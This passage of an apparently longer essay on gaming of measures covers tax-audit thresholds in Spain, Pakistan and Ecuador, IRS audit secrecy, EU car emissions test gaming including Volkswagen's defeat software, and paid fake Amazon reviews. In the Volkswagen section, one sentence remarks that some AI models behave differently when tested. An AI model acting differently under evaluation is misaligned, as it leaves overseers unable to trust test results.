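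Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez estimate that firms near the threshold cut their reported turnover by €94,000 on average, or about 1.6 per cent. This average includes firms that did not respond, and about two-thirds of the firms expected just above the threshold were still there. For firms that did respond, the estimate is between €276,000 and €520,000. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez describe this range as an average too, but their method measures the width of the turnover range that firms left. Firms that started closer to the threshold needed a smaller cut to get below it, so the typical cut was probably smaller than estimated.

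A tax break for small firms does not seem to explain why firms stayed below €6 million. Spain gave small firms a corporate tax rate 5 percentage points lower, with a turnover limit that rose from €1.5 million to €8 million over the period, but firms did not bunch at that limit. It seems odd that they would report lower turnover to avoid an auditor but not to get a lower tax rate. The most likely explanation is that many of them expected closer monitoring to be very expensive.

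Differences between industries support the same conclusion. In metal manufacturing, transport and specialised construction, where less than 10 per cent of sales go to consumers, the average response was between €110,000 and €150,000. For retailers, restaurants and hotels, which make more than 80 per cent of their sales to consumers, it was €60,000 to €70,000. A business customer keeps the invoice to claim a tax credit, and a skilled auditor can compare it with the seller's accounts, but a diner who pays cash leaves no such record. An extra auditor is therefore less of a threat to restaurants than to manufacturers, even though restaurants may well evade more tax.

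### False reports or lower output

A firm can get below €6 million by selling less or by reporting less. Selling less reduces output, while hiding sales reduces government revenue and makes the firm look smaller in official statistics than it is. Both responses produce the same bunching, so to distinguish between them, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at what firms spent on materials and wages.

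Firms that bunch below the threshold by producing less are more productive than the naturally smaller firms around them. They need fewer inputs for each euro of sales, which lowers the average ratios of input spending to sales just below the threshold. Firms that hide sales raise these ratios, because they report the inputs for goods whose sale they conceal. A firm can also overstate its materials, which lowers both its reported profit and its value-added tax, and understate its wages to save payroll tax.

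| What bunching firms do | Materials as a share of turnover, on crossing the line | Wages as a share of turnover, on crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| Produce less | jumps up | jumps up |
| Hide sales only | jumps down | jumps down |
| Hide sales, overstate materials, understate wages | jumps down | jumps up |
| Observed in Spain | down, from almost 80 to 78 per cent | up, from 10 to 11 per cent |

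The Spanish figures fit false reporting best, but the jumps at the threshold do not measure the effect of monitoring, because firms choose which side to be on. Perhaps firms with many workers find it harder to hide sales, because any worker might reveal them. Those firms would then stay above the threshold and raise the wage ratio there. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this explanation because industries with larger firms did not bunch any less. That evidence is fairly weak, since a comparison of 16 industries shows little about firms within one industry. Taxable profits are stronger evidence. They averaged about 5 per cent of turnover below the threshold and 6 per cent above it, and the gap persisted well away from the threshold, where few firms had any reason to bunch.

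Some owners instead split their business into several companies, a practice the Spanish tax agency has documented. This resembles the factory sending its waste through an unmonitored pipe. Each company can accurately report a small turnover, so an auditor who checked each company's books separately would find nothing wrong.

Pakistan's company tax makes it easier to separate evasion from real output. A firm had to pay 35 per cent of its profit or 0.5 per cent of its turnover, whichever was more. The two amounts were equal when profit was 1.43 per cent of turnover (0.5 divided by 35). A false invoice for 100 rupees saved a firm 35 rupees in tax above that rate but nothing below it, where costs no longer affected the bill. The incentive to produce was nearly the same on both sides, since the turnover tax took only half a rupee from each extra 100 rupees of sales.

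Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, reports sharp bunching at the switching point of 1.43 per cent. Changes in real output could explain all of it only if a 0.5 per cent tax on sales had made firms cut production by about two-thirds, which is not believable. The bunching vanished in 2008, when there was no turnover tax, and appeared at the new switching point of 2.86 per cent in 2010, when the rate rose to 1 per cent. Spain's threshold was fixed, so it could not provide this kind of check.

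Waseem estimates that moving firms from the profit tax to the turnover tax reduced evasion by 60 to 70 per cent of corporate income. A government might therefore prefer to tax turnover, which is a less accurate indicator of what a firm can afford but is harder to manipulate. However, a turnover tax is charged again at each stage of production and weighs heavily on firms with thin margins. Waseem calculates that a government with a 35 per cent tax rate should compromise by letting firms deduct only about half of their costs, although the model behind this figure leaves out the build-up of tax across stages of production.

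### What happened when Ecuador checked revenue

In 2011 and 2012 Ecuador's tax authority compared companies' old tax returns with what customers, card companies, customs and banks had reported. It emailed almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct returns on which they had declared too little revenue. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compares the returns before and after the notices. The tax years were already over, so firms could change what they reported but not what they had produced.

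Only 11 to 19 per cent of firms filed an amendment, depending on the year of the return. Some emails never arrived, and under Ecuadorian law the authority could prosecute a firm for failing to amend only if an official had delivered the notice by hand. Detecting false figures did little good when the authority lacked the resources to act on them.

When the notice stated the size of the discrepancy, firms that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy. But across all the notices, firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. At these rates, a discrepancy of $100,000 would lead to about $93,000 more revenue, $89,300 more costs and only $3,700 more taxable profit. The authority collected about $2 million. It would have collected around $23 million from the firms that amended their returns if they had corrected their revenue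 and changed nothing else.

Carrillo and colleagues doubt that many firms had honestly forgotten some sales along with the costs that went with them. Of the firms that received notices, 28 per cent had originally reported no revenue, which is hard to do by accident. If firms had overlooked part of their business, the profit rate on that part should resemble the rate on the rest, but the correlation between the two was practically zero. On the cost side, firms most often changed the entry for "Other Administrative Costs", which is difficult for an official to check.

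Still, some of the costs that firms added when the authority found their missing sales may have been genuine. Tax officials told the researchers that they relied heavily on a firm's profit rate when choosing whom to audit. A firm with sales of $500,000 that wants to declare a profit of only $10,000 would show a profit rate of 2 per cent, which looks suspicious. If it leaves out $400,000 of both sales and costs, it declares the same profit at a more respectable rate of 10 per cent. If the authority then finds the missing sales, the firm can add back the real costs it left out. There was some sign of this in the wider data, where 5 per cent of the returns that showed tax due reported lower costs than third parties had recorded. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the new costs were probably false. Whether genuine or false, the added costs limited the increase in the firms'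 taxable profit.

Verifying revenue alone mostly gave firms a reason to adjust another line of their tax returns. One proposal is to let firms deduct only costs that officials can easily verify, and to strengthen ordinary audits for the rest.

### Secrecy

Spain announced its threshold for closer monitoring, and firms arranged their accounts around it, whereas the United States keeps its main audit formula secret. The IRS gives each tax return a DIF score, based on the discriminant function, a statistical technique for sorting cases into groups. According to an IRS manual, a higher score generally means that an audit is more likely to be worthwhile, and the agency developed the formulas from the results of its research audits. In a later IRS study of a separate score for unreported income, experts reviewed returns with high and low scores to see whether the score could distinguish between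 them.

American law protects the "standards used or to be used for the selection of returns". In legal advice, the IRS (2019) concluded that it could withhold a DIF score on that basis, even when a party to a lawsuit asked for it. The argument for secrecy is that if taxpayers knew a deduction above 10 per cent of income raised the score sharply, many would claim 9.9 per cent. It is hard to establish how much gaming secrecy prevents, because outsiders cannot look for bunching at a threshold they don't know.

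Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that a secret measure can work only if people understand the goal without knowing the measure, since otherwise they won't know what to do. Taxpayers meet this condition reasonably well, because they know they are supposed to declare all their income. But secrecy tends to wear off, as people learn from who gets rewarded or punished, and officials may leak. Ecuador's selection method was confidential too, yet many business owners and accountants told Carrillo and colleagues that they paid close attention to their profit rate.

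Ecuador also happened to try both secrecy and disclosure. In the notices about 2008 returns, the authority told firms that it had found a discrepancy but not how large it was. These firms raised revenue by only 36 cents for each dollar of discrepancy, compared with 93 cents when they knew the amount. Only 6 per cent matched the authority's figure exactly, against 39 and 35 per cent in the later rounds. Firms that had to guess evidently guessed low. On the other hand, the disclosed figure also showed firms how much they could safely go on hiding, since third-party records miss some sales. (The authority had selected firms somewhat differently for the 2008 round, so this was not a proper experiment.)

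### Random audits and other defences

A taxpayer cannot lower the chance of a random audit by changing the return. But random audits deter little unless they are frequent or the fines are heavy. Let p be the probability that the authority catches an evader, who must then pay the missing tax plus a fine of θ times that tax. For each pound of tax hidden,

expected gain = 1 − p(1 + θ)

If the tax authority catches 1 evader in 100 and the fine equals the missing tax, the expected gain from evasion is 98 pence per pound of tax evaded. With that fine, evasion stops being profitable on average only when the chance of being caught reaches one half. No authority could audit half of all taxpayers, so authorities select suspicious returns to audit.

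Random audits have another use, which is to supply the data for a score. An authority that learns only from returns its old score selected will find out very little about the evaders that the score missed. The IRS built its early formulas on in-depth audits of a probability sample, meaning that chance decided which returns went in. A tax office that replaces its formula with a machine-learning model still needs cases of this kind, and it needs new ones as taxpayers adapt. (Researchers have also begun to try out tax rules on simulated taxpayers that learn.)

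Manheim suggests randomising the measure as well, for instance by drawing the weights in a score at random. Gaming any one component then brings less benefit on average, and the authority can later compare how different weights performed. However, random weights fit the goal less well than deliberately chosen ones.

Another of Manheim's strategies is diversification, which means using several measures so that an agent who improves one may worsen another. Ecuador's experience suggests pairing a check on revenue with a check on costs, because firms could offset higher reported revenue by reporting higher costs. Adding measures does not help if agents can fake them all in the same way.

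An authority can also decide part of the measure after returns are filed. Ecuador did something close to this when it cross-checked returns against third-party data that it had not yet been using systematically when firms filed. The surprise works best the first time, and officials who choose the criteria afterwards can use them to favour friends or punish enemies. Manheim recommends leaving only some details open, such as the weights, and giving the choice to someone not directly involved. He supports these proposals with reasoning and examples but does not measure how well they work.

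The main objection to all of these defences is that they are unfair. Under random selection, two people with identical returns get different treatment, and an honest one may spend weeks finding receipts. Under a secret score, taxpayers cannot find out why the authority chose them, or whether the formula selects people like them more often. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, describes selection as giving all taxpayers equitable consideration while making the most efficient use of staff. Those aims can conflict, since the most productive audits may fall mainly on one group.

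One partial answer is to hide the formula from taxpayers but show it to an inspector. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the IRS's selection criteria and controls for small businesses and the self-employed, along with more than 200 audit files. Because the files were not a probability sample, GAO could identify weaknesses in the procedure but not estimate how often it treated people unfairly. Designers can instead publish a score that they have already corrected for the manipulation it will provoke, as researchers have tried with lending scores.

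## Car makers and the emissions test

European car makers knew what their emissions test would involve, down to the second, whereas American taxpayers have to guess how the IRS will score them. The European Union wants cars to emit less carbon dioxide (CO2) and fewer harmful gases on the road. Regulators could not measure every car's emissions there, so their indicator was the result of a laboratory test that each new model has to take before it goes on sale.

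### What the laboratory measures

Until 2017 the test was the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how it worked. A professional driver took the car through a set series of speeds and accelerations on a dynamometer, which is a treadmill for cars. One part of the test imitated city driving and another imitated highway driving. The laboratory captured the exhaust and used it to calculate how much fuel the car had burned. A separate test, in which the car coasted to a stop, measured its aerodynamics. A car's CO2 emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns, so its CO2 rating and its fuel consumption rating are the same figure in different units.

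A fixed cycle makes results comparable, which they would not be if one car were tested on a cold, hilly route and another on a warm, flat one. But a maker that knows the cycle can prepare for it, and an engineer who saves fuel only at the speeds in the test gets full credit for the saving.

For about a decade the fuel rating served mainly to inform buyers, through advertisements and labels. Then much more money came to depend on it. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average CO2 rating of the cars each maker sells. It enforced the limit from 2012 and tightened it until 2015. No maker met the limit when the EU announced it, and makers that left their cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Between 2008 and 2010 France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands also tied car taxes to the rating.

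### Taping the seams and tuning the engine

The cheapest response was to modify the test car, which European rules did not expressly prohibit. According to the press and industry accounts that Reynaert and Sallee collected, makers removed optional equipment to save weight, took off mirrors and roof racks, taped down seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2016), an earlier version of the study, adds that makers fitted special low-resistance tyres just for the test. The car makers paid the outside firms that ran the tests. The expense of preparing cars was largely one-off, since a trick that worked on one test car would probably work on the next.

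Makers could also change the cars they sold, by fitting technology that does unusually well on the test cycle or by tuning the engine for the speeds used in the test. For example, an engine that switches itself off at a standstill saves a lot of fuel in a test with long stops but hardly any on a motorway. The customer still gets a device that saves some fuel, so fitting it is gaming only to the extent that the rating improves by more than the car does on the road. An inspector would find it hard to distinguish this kind of gaming from ordinary engineering.

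Volkswagen went further and broke the law by installing software that recognised the test and changed how the car behaved. Some AI models also behave differently when they are tested. The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage health, rather than CO2. Drivers will eventually notice the cost if their car burns more fuel than promised, but they cannot detect extra nitrogen oxides.

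### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software designed to detect an emissions test. Software can detect a test because a car on a dynamometer behaves unusually, for example by following a known schedule of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced their effectiveness in normal driving. On the road, the cars with 2-litre engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and those with 3-litre engines up to nine times.

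The cheating came to light because researchers measured emissions outside the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to test diesel cars in ordinary use, with an award of about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The team fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them over several set routes (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). Two of the cars were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxide, and the other 5 to 20 times the limit (WVU Today, 2015).

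These measurements showed a discrepancy but not its cause, which might have been a fault. The report came out in May 2014. Volkswagen did not admit until September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator had demanded an explanation, that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. A week after publicly accusing the company, the EPA announced that it would also screen cars for such software.

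In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Together these come to about $7,300 per car, not counting separate settlements over the cars themselves. The European makers who taped over seams faced no comparable penalties. Reynaert and Sallee suspect that these makers were encouraged by how many others were doing the same, because a regulator can force one company's cars off the market but can hardly do so to most of the industry.

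### The gap between the rating and the road

To measure how far European fuel ratings had drifted from actual consumption, Reynaert and Sallee used records from TravelCard NV, a Dutch company whose cards drivers use to pay for fuel. Most of these drivers had a company car and an employer who paid for the fuel. At each visit the pump recorded the litres bought, and the driver typed in the distance on the odometer. After discarding unreliable entries, Reynaert and Sallee had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. For each purchase they calculated

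gap = (consumption on the road − official rating) / official rating

The average driver bought 45 litres of fuel after travelling 671 kilometres, which is 6.7 litres per 100 kilometres. If the car's official rating was 4.5 litres per 100 kilometres, its actual consumption was 49 per cent higher.

The average gap between rated and on-road fuel consumption was between 12 and 20 per cent for cars released up to 2006 and almost 55 per cent for those released in 2014. From 2006 to 2014 the average rating of new cars fell from 6.2 litres per 100 km to less than 4, but consumption on the road fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65 per cent of the improvement in the ratings since the policy began was false.

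Growth in the gap is evidence of gaming if nothing else explains it, whereas a gap in any one year could exist because the test never resembled Dutch driving. Traffic, fuel prices and driving habits also changed over the period, so Reynaert and Sallee compared cars released in different years but driven at the same time. A car released in 2008 and another released in 2009, both driven in 2010, faced the same fuel prices and much the same traffic. After they also allowed for model, type of fuel and annual distance, the gap was still about 41 percentage points larger for cars released in 2014 than for those released in 1998 or before. When they allowed for the car's age as well, which required assuming that the gap was constant before 2006, the increase was 34 points.

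They also considered whether people drive less carefully when their car uses less fuel. If so, the gap should have grown faster for diesel cars, which are about 30 per cent more efficient, but it did not. The gap grew at every car maker, and the spread between models did not widen. One would expect this if the whole industry was using similar tricks, because a limit on each maker's average gives it a reason to game every model.

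Reynaert and Sallee's study has no comparison group, because the EU announced its limit years ahead and applied it to every maker. They call their evidence suggestive but cannot think of a plausible alternative explanation. They also cite Tanaka's 2017 study of Japan, where the fuel standards have notches, so Tanaka could compare the gaps of cars on either side of a notch. Company drivers who don't pay for fuel may drive differently from other people, but that would affect the growth of the gap only if the difference changed over time. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) has since found that the fuel-card data can be verified against data from monitors inside the cars.

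Buyers' labels had shown the test results all along, so makers could already have gained from misleading buyers. Yet the gap between test and on-road results became large only once taxes and fines depended on the rating. This is better evidence for Goodhart's law than British monetary policy provides, because the indicator was in use for years before the authorities relied on it for control.

### Did buyers gain?

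Car buyers seem to be the obvious victims. Suppose a car burns 6 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres and lasts for 200,000 kilometres. At €1.50 a litre, its fuel will cost €18,000. If the maker games the test so that the car's rated fuel consumption is 5 per cent too low, a buyer who trusts the rating will expect to pay €17,100.

When there is no limit on emissions, this mistake hurts buyers in two ways. The maker can charge more for a car that seems cheap to run, which Reynaert and Sallee call the price effect. Some people also buy a car that they would not have chosen if they had known its true cost, which is the choice distortion. The loss from distorted choices is roughly a triangle:

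loss ≈ ½ × fuel cost that buyers overlook × extra cars that they buy by mistake

More gaming increases both the overlooked cost and the number of mistaken purchases, so doubling the gaming roughly quadruples the loss.

Under an emissions limit, gaming can lower car prices rather than raise them. An honest maker has to fit expensive technology or raise the prices of its less efficient models to steer customers towards the efficient ones. Gaming avoids some of that expense, and competition leads makers to pass part of the saving on to buyers. Reynaert and Sallee estimated buyers' preferences from car sales in seven European countries before 2008 and then simulated the Dutch market of 2007. In most of their scenarios, makers had to cut their average rating by 5 per cent and did so entirely by gaming, and buyers fully believed the ratings.

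| Scenario, with 5 per cent gaming | Price effect | Choice distortion | Net effect on buyers, € per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | −7 | −17 | −24 |
| 3 per cent cut, honest makers would shift sales | +34 | −18 | +16 |
| 5 per cent cut, honest makers would shift sales | +232 | −17 | +215 |
| 10 per cent cut, honest makers would shift sales | +628 | −13 | +615 |
| 5 per cent cut, honest makers would add cheap technology | −358 | −17 | −375 |
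| 5 per cent cut, technology costs as much as the fuel it saves | +90 | −17 | +73 |
| 5 per cent cut, technology costs rise with each improvement | +142 | −16 | +126 |

In the main scenario, with a 5 per cent cut through shifting sales, honest compliance would have raised the median car price by €1,860. Buyers therefore gained €215 per household from gaming, even though it fooled them. In a scenario where makers could have complied with cheap technology, gaming left buyers €375 worse off. That scenario takes at face value an engineering study for the EU in which the technology costs less than the fuel it saves, so honest compliance would have benefited buyers.

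The calculation leaves out the second-hand market and the people harmed by exhaust fumes and climate change. In the main scenario, gaming made the average new car's emissions 6.3 per cent higher than under honest compliance, and makers sold more cars. Reynaert and Sallee note that most of the climate damage falls on future generations and on people who do not buy cars in Europe. Governments also lose revenue if their car taxes depend on the rating.

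The effect of gaming on society as a whole depends on how much damage a tonne of CO2 does and what honest compliance would have cost. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that a standard as costly as the one in their main scenario would be worthwhile only if the damage came to at least €286 a tonne, which is more than conventional estimates and the $40 they use elsewhere in the study. On those assumptions the standard was too strict, and gaming it may have done some good. But the assumptions are doubtful, because Reynaert's earlier research found that makers had responded with a mixture of new technology and gaming. If the technology was as cheap as engineers thought, gaming hurt buyers and everyone else.

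The simulation also assumes much less gaming than actually occurred. A gap of 12 per cent means that the rating is 89 per cent of actual consumption, and a gap of 55 per cent means that it is 65 per cent. By 2014, ratings had therefore fallen by about a quarter relative to actual consumption, around five times the gaming in the simulation. Gaming on that scale would make the loss from distorted choices about 25 times as large, but the EU's limit was also much stricter than a 5 per cent cut, so avoiding it was more valuable. The study convincingly shows that buyers can gain from gaming that fools them, but it is less certain that European buyers did gain, and the study does not show that the gaming was harmless.

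If buyers do gain, that helps to explain why the practice lasted. Customers usually punish a company that cheats them, but Reynaert and Sallee argue in the 2016 version of their study that they have little reason to do so when the cheating keeps prices down. Competitors have a reason to cheat too. In the simulation with a limit, the only maker to game the test raises its profits by 38 per cent, while the only maker to stay honest loses 16 per cent. Reynaert and Sallee see this as a reason to tax fuel instead. Drivers pay fuel tax on every litre they actually burn, so a false rating does not reduce the tax, and buyers would want accurate ratings.

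### A new test, road tests and monitors

From September 2017 the EU began replacing the old cycle with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is meant to be closer to real driving. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) measured the effect in an ICCT report, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, partly using figures that drivers posted on a German website. By that measure, the gap between official and real-world CO2 values grew from 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 to about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016, but was 11 to 12 per cent for WLTP cars registered between 2021 and 2023. The new test helped, although the gap has slowly started to grow again.

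The EU added a road test for nitrogen oxides, using portable equipment like the West Virginia team's. Preparations began before the Volkswagen scandal. When ICCT (2014), a study of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, was published in October 2014, a group was already drafting the road test, and its members had supplied most of the study's European data. Traffic, weather and gradients vary on the road, so software cannot recognise the test by a fixed schedule of speeds. But the test limits nitrogen oxides and particles, not CO2, so it did not close the gap between official and actual fuel consumption.

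Since 2021, the EU has required a fuel consumption monitor in every new car except those that run only on electricity or hydrogen. The monitor records the total fuel the car has burned and the distance it has travelled. Manufacturers collect the data over the air or when a car comes in for repair, and since 2023 national authorities have also collected them at periodic inspections if the owner agrees. The latest dataset from the European Environment Agency covers 9.9 million cars and vans. A maker can specially prepare a car for a one-day laboratory test, but it cannot do this for millions of cars over years of ordinary driving. National authorities must also retest cars already in use to verify their official ratings, according to the European Commission.

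Díaz and colleagues used data from monitors in about 8 million cars and found that petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, emitted 18 per cent more CO2 than their ratings if registered in 2021 and 19 per cent more if registered in 2023. Some of this gap must be the normal difference between a laboratory and a road, but even a slowly growing gap can cancel out a small improvement in ratings. The average rating of new cars, excluding those with zero emissions, fell by 16 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that the cars' actual emissions fell by 1 per cent.

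### Plug-in hybrids

The discrepancy is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which have a battery that the owner can charge from the mains as well as an engine. Their emissions depend on how often people charge them, which no laboratory can measure. The official rating therefore relies on an assumed share of electric driving, the utility factor. In simplified form,

rating = (1 − assumed electric share) × emissions when running on the engine

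The campaign group T&E reports that official ratings assume plug-in hybrids run on electricity 84 per cent of the time, while the actual share is 27 per cent. With those shares, a car that emits 150 grams of CO2 per kilometre on its engine is rated at 24 grams but emits about 110. Actual emissions are higher still, because the engine often runs even in electric mode.

The newest figures, for cars registered in 2024, come from T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. It uses European Environment Agency data from 220,000 plug-in hybrids, which emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, against an official 24. Conventional cars emitted 169 grams, so plug-in hybrids were only 14 per cent cleaner. T&E campaigns for stricter rules, but Díaz and colleagues also found that the gap had widened, from 265 per cent for plug-in hybrids registered in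 2021 to 401 per cent for those registered in 2023.

Regulators assumed too much electric driving, and many owners seldom charged their cars, so this gap could arise without any maker tampering with a test. But makers can exploit the formula, because it assumes more electric driving for a car with a longer electric range. A bigger battery therefore lowers the rating even if drivers charge no more often. Peter Mock, who directs the ICCT in Europe, says in Autocar Philippines' *Plug-in hybrid cars emit more pollution than official CO2 ratings* that longer ranges have not led to more electric driving.

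Such ratings distort the official average for all new cars. The European Environment Agency reported an average of 96.7 grams for 2025, when plug-in hybrids made up 9.7 per cent of registrations. If those cars had the same 121-gram discrepancy as the 2024 models, they alone made the average about 12 grams too low.

The EU lowered the share of driving that plug-in hybrids are assumed to do on electricity in 2025 and scheduled another reduction for 2027. TNO expected the gap between real-world and official emissions in the Netherlands to fall from around 300 per cent to about 200 per cent in 2027, so the corrected ratings would still be far too low. Car makers have lobbied to cancel the 2027 change, and a draft in the European Parliament would suspend further corrections, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026).

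The European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans* explains that the Commission also has until 31 December 2026 to publish a method for using the monitors' data to adjust each maker's results from 2030, and to assess whether this is feasible. Díaz and colleagues propose tightening a maker's future targets in proportion to any growth in its gap, which would remove most of the benefit of gaming the laboratory test. It would also give makers a reason to tamper with the monitors, which they install themselves. ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) stresses that the monitors can provide reliable data only if they are accurate. Makers already have to demonstrate this accuracy before a model goes on sale and in later checks on production, and these checks will matter much more if fines come to depend on the readings.

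## Sellers, shoppers and online retailers' ratings

Online shoppers rely largely on ratings from earlier customers, unlike car buyers, whose fuel ratings come from a laboratory. Anybody with an account can leave a rating, so a seller can improve its score without engineers by offering strangers refunds in return for five stars.

### What a search ranking uses

Someone who searches a large online shop for a humidifier may get thousands of results and look at only the first page or two. The retailer wants to list first the products that shoppers will buy and be happy with, but it can't know in advance which those are. Reviews indicate how satisfied earlier buyers were. Sales indicate that people were willing to pay for a product. Clicks indicate that a listing looked relevant, though a good photograph can attract clicks to a poor product.

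Amazon's ranking formulas are secret. In *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work*, Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021) explain that a product's ratings affect its place in the search results, and they think the number of reviews probably does too. Amazon also publishes a Best Seller Rank, which orders products by recent sales, so a lower number is better. All these indicators affect one another. More people see a product near the top of the results, so it sells more and collects more reviews, which may keep it near the top. A seller who fakes reviews can therefore gain genuine sales.

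### How sellers buy five stars

Earlier researchers had mostly inferred fake reviews from suspicious patterns. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) watched sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020 there were about 23 such groups, each with some 16,000 members and 568 new requests, although many people and sellers used several groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, but they soon reappeared.

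The reviewer bought the product at full price, posted a five-star review and got the money back through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products, the seller added a commission, which averaged $6.24. To make the reviews look honest, sellers gave reviewers search terms instead of a link, asked them to wait ten days before posting, and encouraged long reviews with photographs. They also recruited only people in the United States who had reviewed products before. Because the reviewer had paid Amazon, the review carried the label "Verified Purchase", which is supposed to reassure shoppers.

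Research assistants picked requests from the groups roughly at random, found the products on Amazon and noted when each seller's requests began and ended. They collected a sample of about 1,500 products between October 2019 and June 2020. The recorded request dates are approximate, since ratings started to rise about two weeks before the first request they saw.

The typical product in the sample had been on sale for five months and already had 45 reviews. The products' average rating was 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for competitors on the same search pages, though earlier campaigns may have inflated the 4.4. The products ranged from humidifiers to teeth whiteners, and hardly any came from a well-known brand. Of the products whose sellers the researchers could trace through American trademark records, 84 per cent came from sellers in mainland China.

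Fake reviews were also cheap. Suppose an item sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the reviewer's payment, so each review costs the seller the $15 item plus about $4.37 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's 8 per cent commission, or about $19.37 in all. An ordinary sale earns the seller $8 after production costs and commission. Work on lending scores has produced a general model of such manipulation costs.

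extra sales needed to break even = cost of one fake review / profit on one ordinary sale

In this example, the seller needs 2.4 extra sales to recover the cost of one fake review. If the item costs $20 to make but still sells for $25, a fake review costs $24.37, an ordinary sale earns only $3, and the seller needs 8.1 extra sales. He and colleagues assume that the cheaper item is the worse one, in which case faking pays best for low-quality goods. Their calculation leaves out the risk of punishment. It also suggests why sellers would seldom buy bad reviews for a competitor. They would have to pay the full price of the competitor's product, and the benefit would be spread over every other seller in the category.

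### What the reviews did for sales

In the first two weeks of a campaign, new ratings were about 0.11 stars higher than otherwise expected, and weekly new reviews rose by more than half. Products moved about a third closer to the top of the search results. Estimated sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20. The ratings gain faded within two to four weeks, but the gains in sales and search position lasted longer.

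Some of the extra sales might have had other causes, because many sellers cut their prices slightly and bought more advertising at the same time. He and colleagues therefore used a purge in mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. The sellers of 74 products had the bad luck to start recruiting around then, and their products gained few or no lasting reviews. The sales rank number of these products rose by 22 per cent, which means that sales got worse. For the 1,307 products whose campaigns began at other times, it fell by 16 per cent. Taken together, those figures imply that fake reviews lowered the rank number by about 31 per cent. (He and colleagues give 45.5 per cent, apparently because they converted a logarithm in the wrong direction.)

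The estimate depends on just 74 unlucky products, which were older than the others and had more reviews, although the researchers used statistical matching to reduce these differences. The purge also happened in mid-March 2020, when the pandemic disrupted American shopping. The method accounts for shocks that affected all products equally, but not for any that affected these 74 differently. But the difference in sales disappeared when the researchers reran the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, so the purge probably did affect sales, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

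### Were buyers misled?

Some economists have argued that fake reviews may do little harm. A good new product faces a cold start, because shoppers won't buy it without reviews and it can't earn reviews until they do. Fake reviews could solve this problem, as advertising does. Dellarocas showed in 2006 that if each further rise in a rating attracts more extra buyers than the last, good sellers may buy more fake reviews than bad sellers do. Every rating would then be too high, but the best products would still have the highest ratings, and shoppers might even learn more than they would without fake reviews.

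If that were happening on Amazon, products should have kept their high ratings and sales after the campaign. Instead, sales fell, average ratings dropped below their level at the start of the campaign, and the share of one-star reviews rose. That share rose most for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, which were the most likely to have a cold-start problem. Two months after their campaigns ended, more than 20 per cent of their new ratings were one star.

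He and colleagues also trained a program to distinguish one-star reviews written after a campaign from those written before it. It was right 61 per cent of the time, only moderately better than guessing. The words it relied on to identify later reviews included "broke", "stop work" and "waste money", while those for earlier reviews had more to do with particular products, such as duvets and milk frothers.

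Part of the fall in ratings would have happened anyway. New products typically start with a perfect average from a handful of reviews, which can only fall. Some customers may also have given one star to lower a rating they thought too high, though even they had presumably expected a better product. The evidence favours deception over advertising, but star ratings don't measure how much money buyers lost.

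Amazon caught many of the fake reviews, but slowly. It eventually deleted about 43 per cent of all reviews of the products in the sample, fake or not. The deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars, against 4.24 for the rest. They were also longer and had more photographs, so Amazon was evidently not fooled by these usual signs of an honest review. Half the deletions took more than 53 days, while half the campaigns lasted six days or less, so the sellers had already made their sales by the time the reviews disappeared.

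Search position also stayed high for at least two months after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, even as Amazon deleted the reviews that had helped to raise it. He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could make fake reviews very unprofitable by lowering a product in the search results when it deletes them. They couldn't tell why Amazon had not done so. It may have been regulating too little, or weighing its reputation against short-term profits from the extra sales.

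Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes black markets for reviews that still operate openly, often through Facebook. AI is also making the text of reviews cheaper. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), Singapore's competition and consumer regulator alleges that one provider supplied about 100 businesses with AI-generated reviews, paid reviewers from the messaging service Telegram and a dashboard for managing ratings. Where a site doesn't require a verified purchase, an AI-written review saves the seller almost all of the $19.37 in the example above.

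### Shoppers who hide what they would pay

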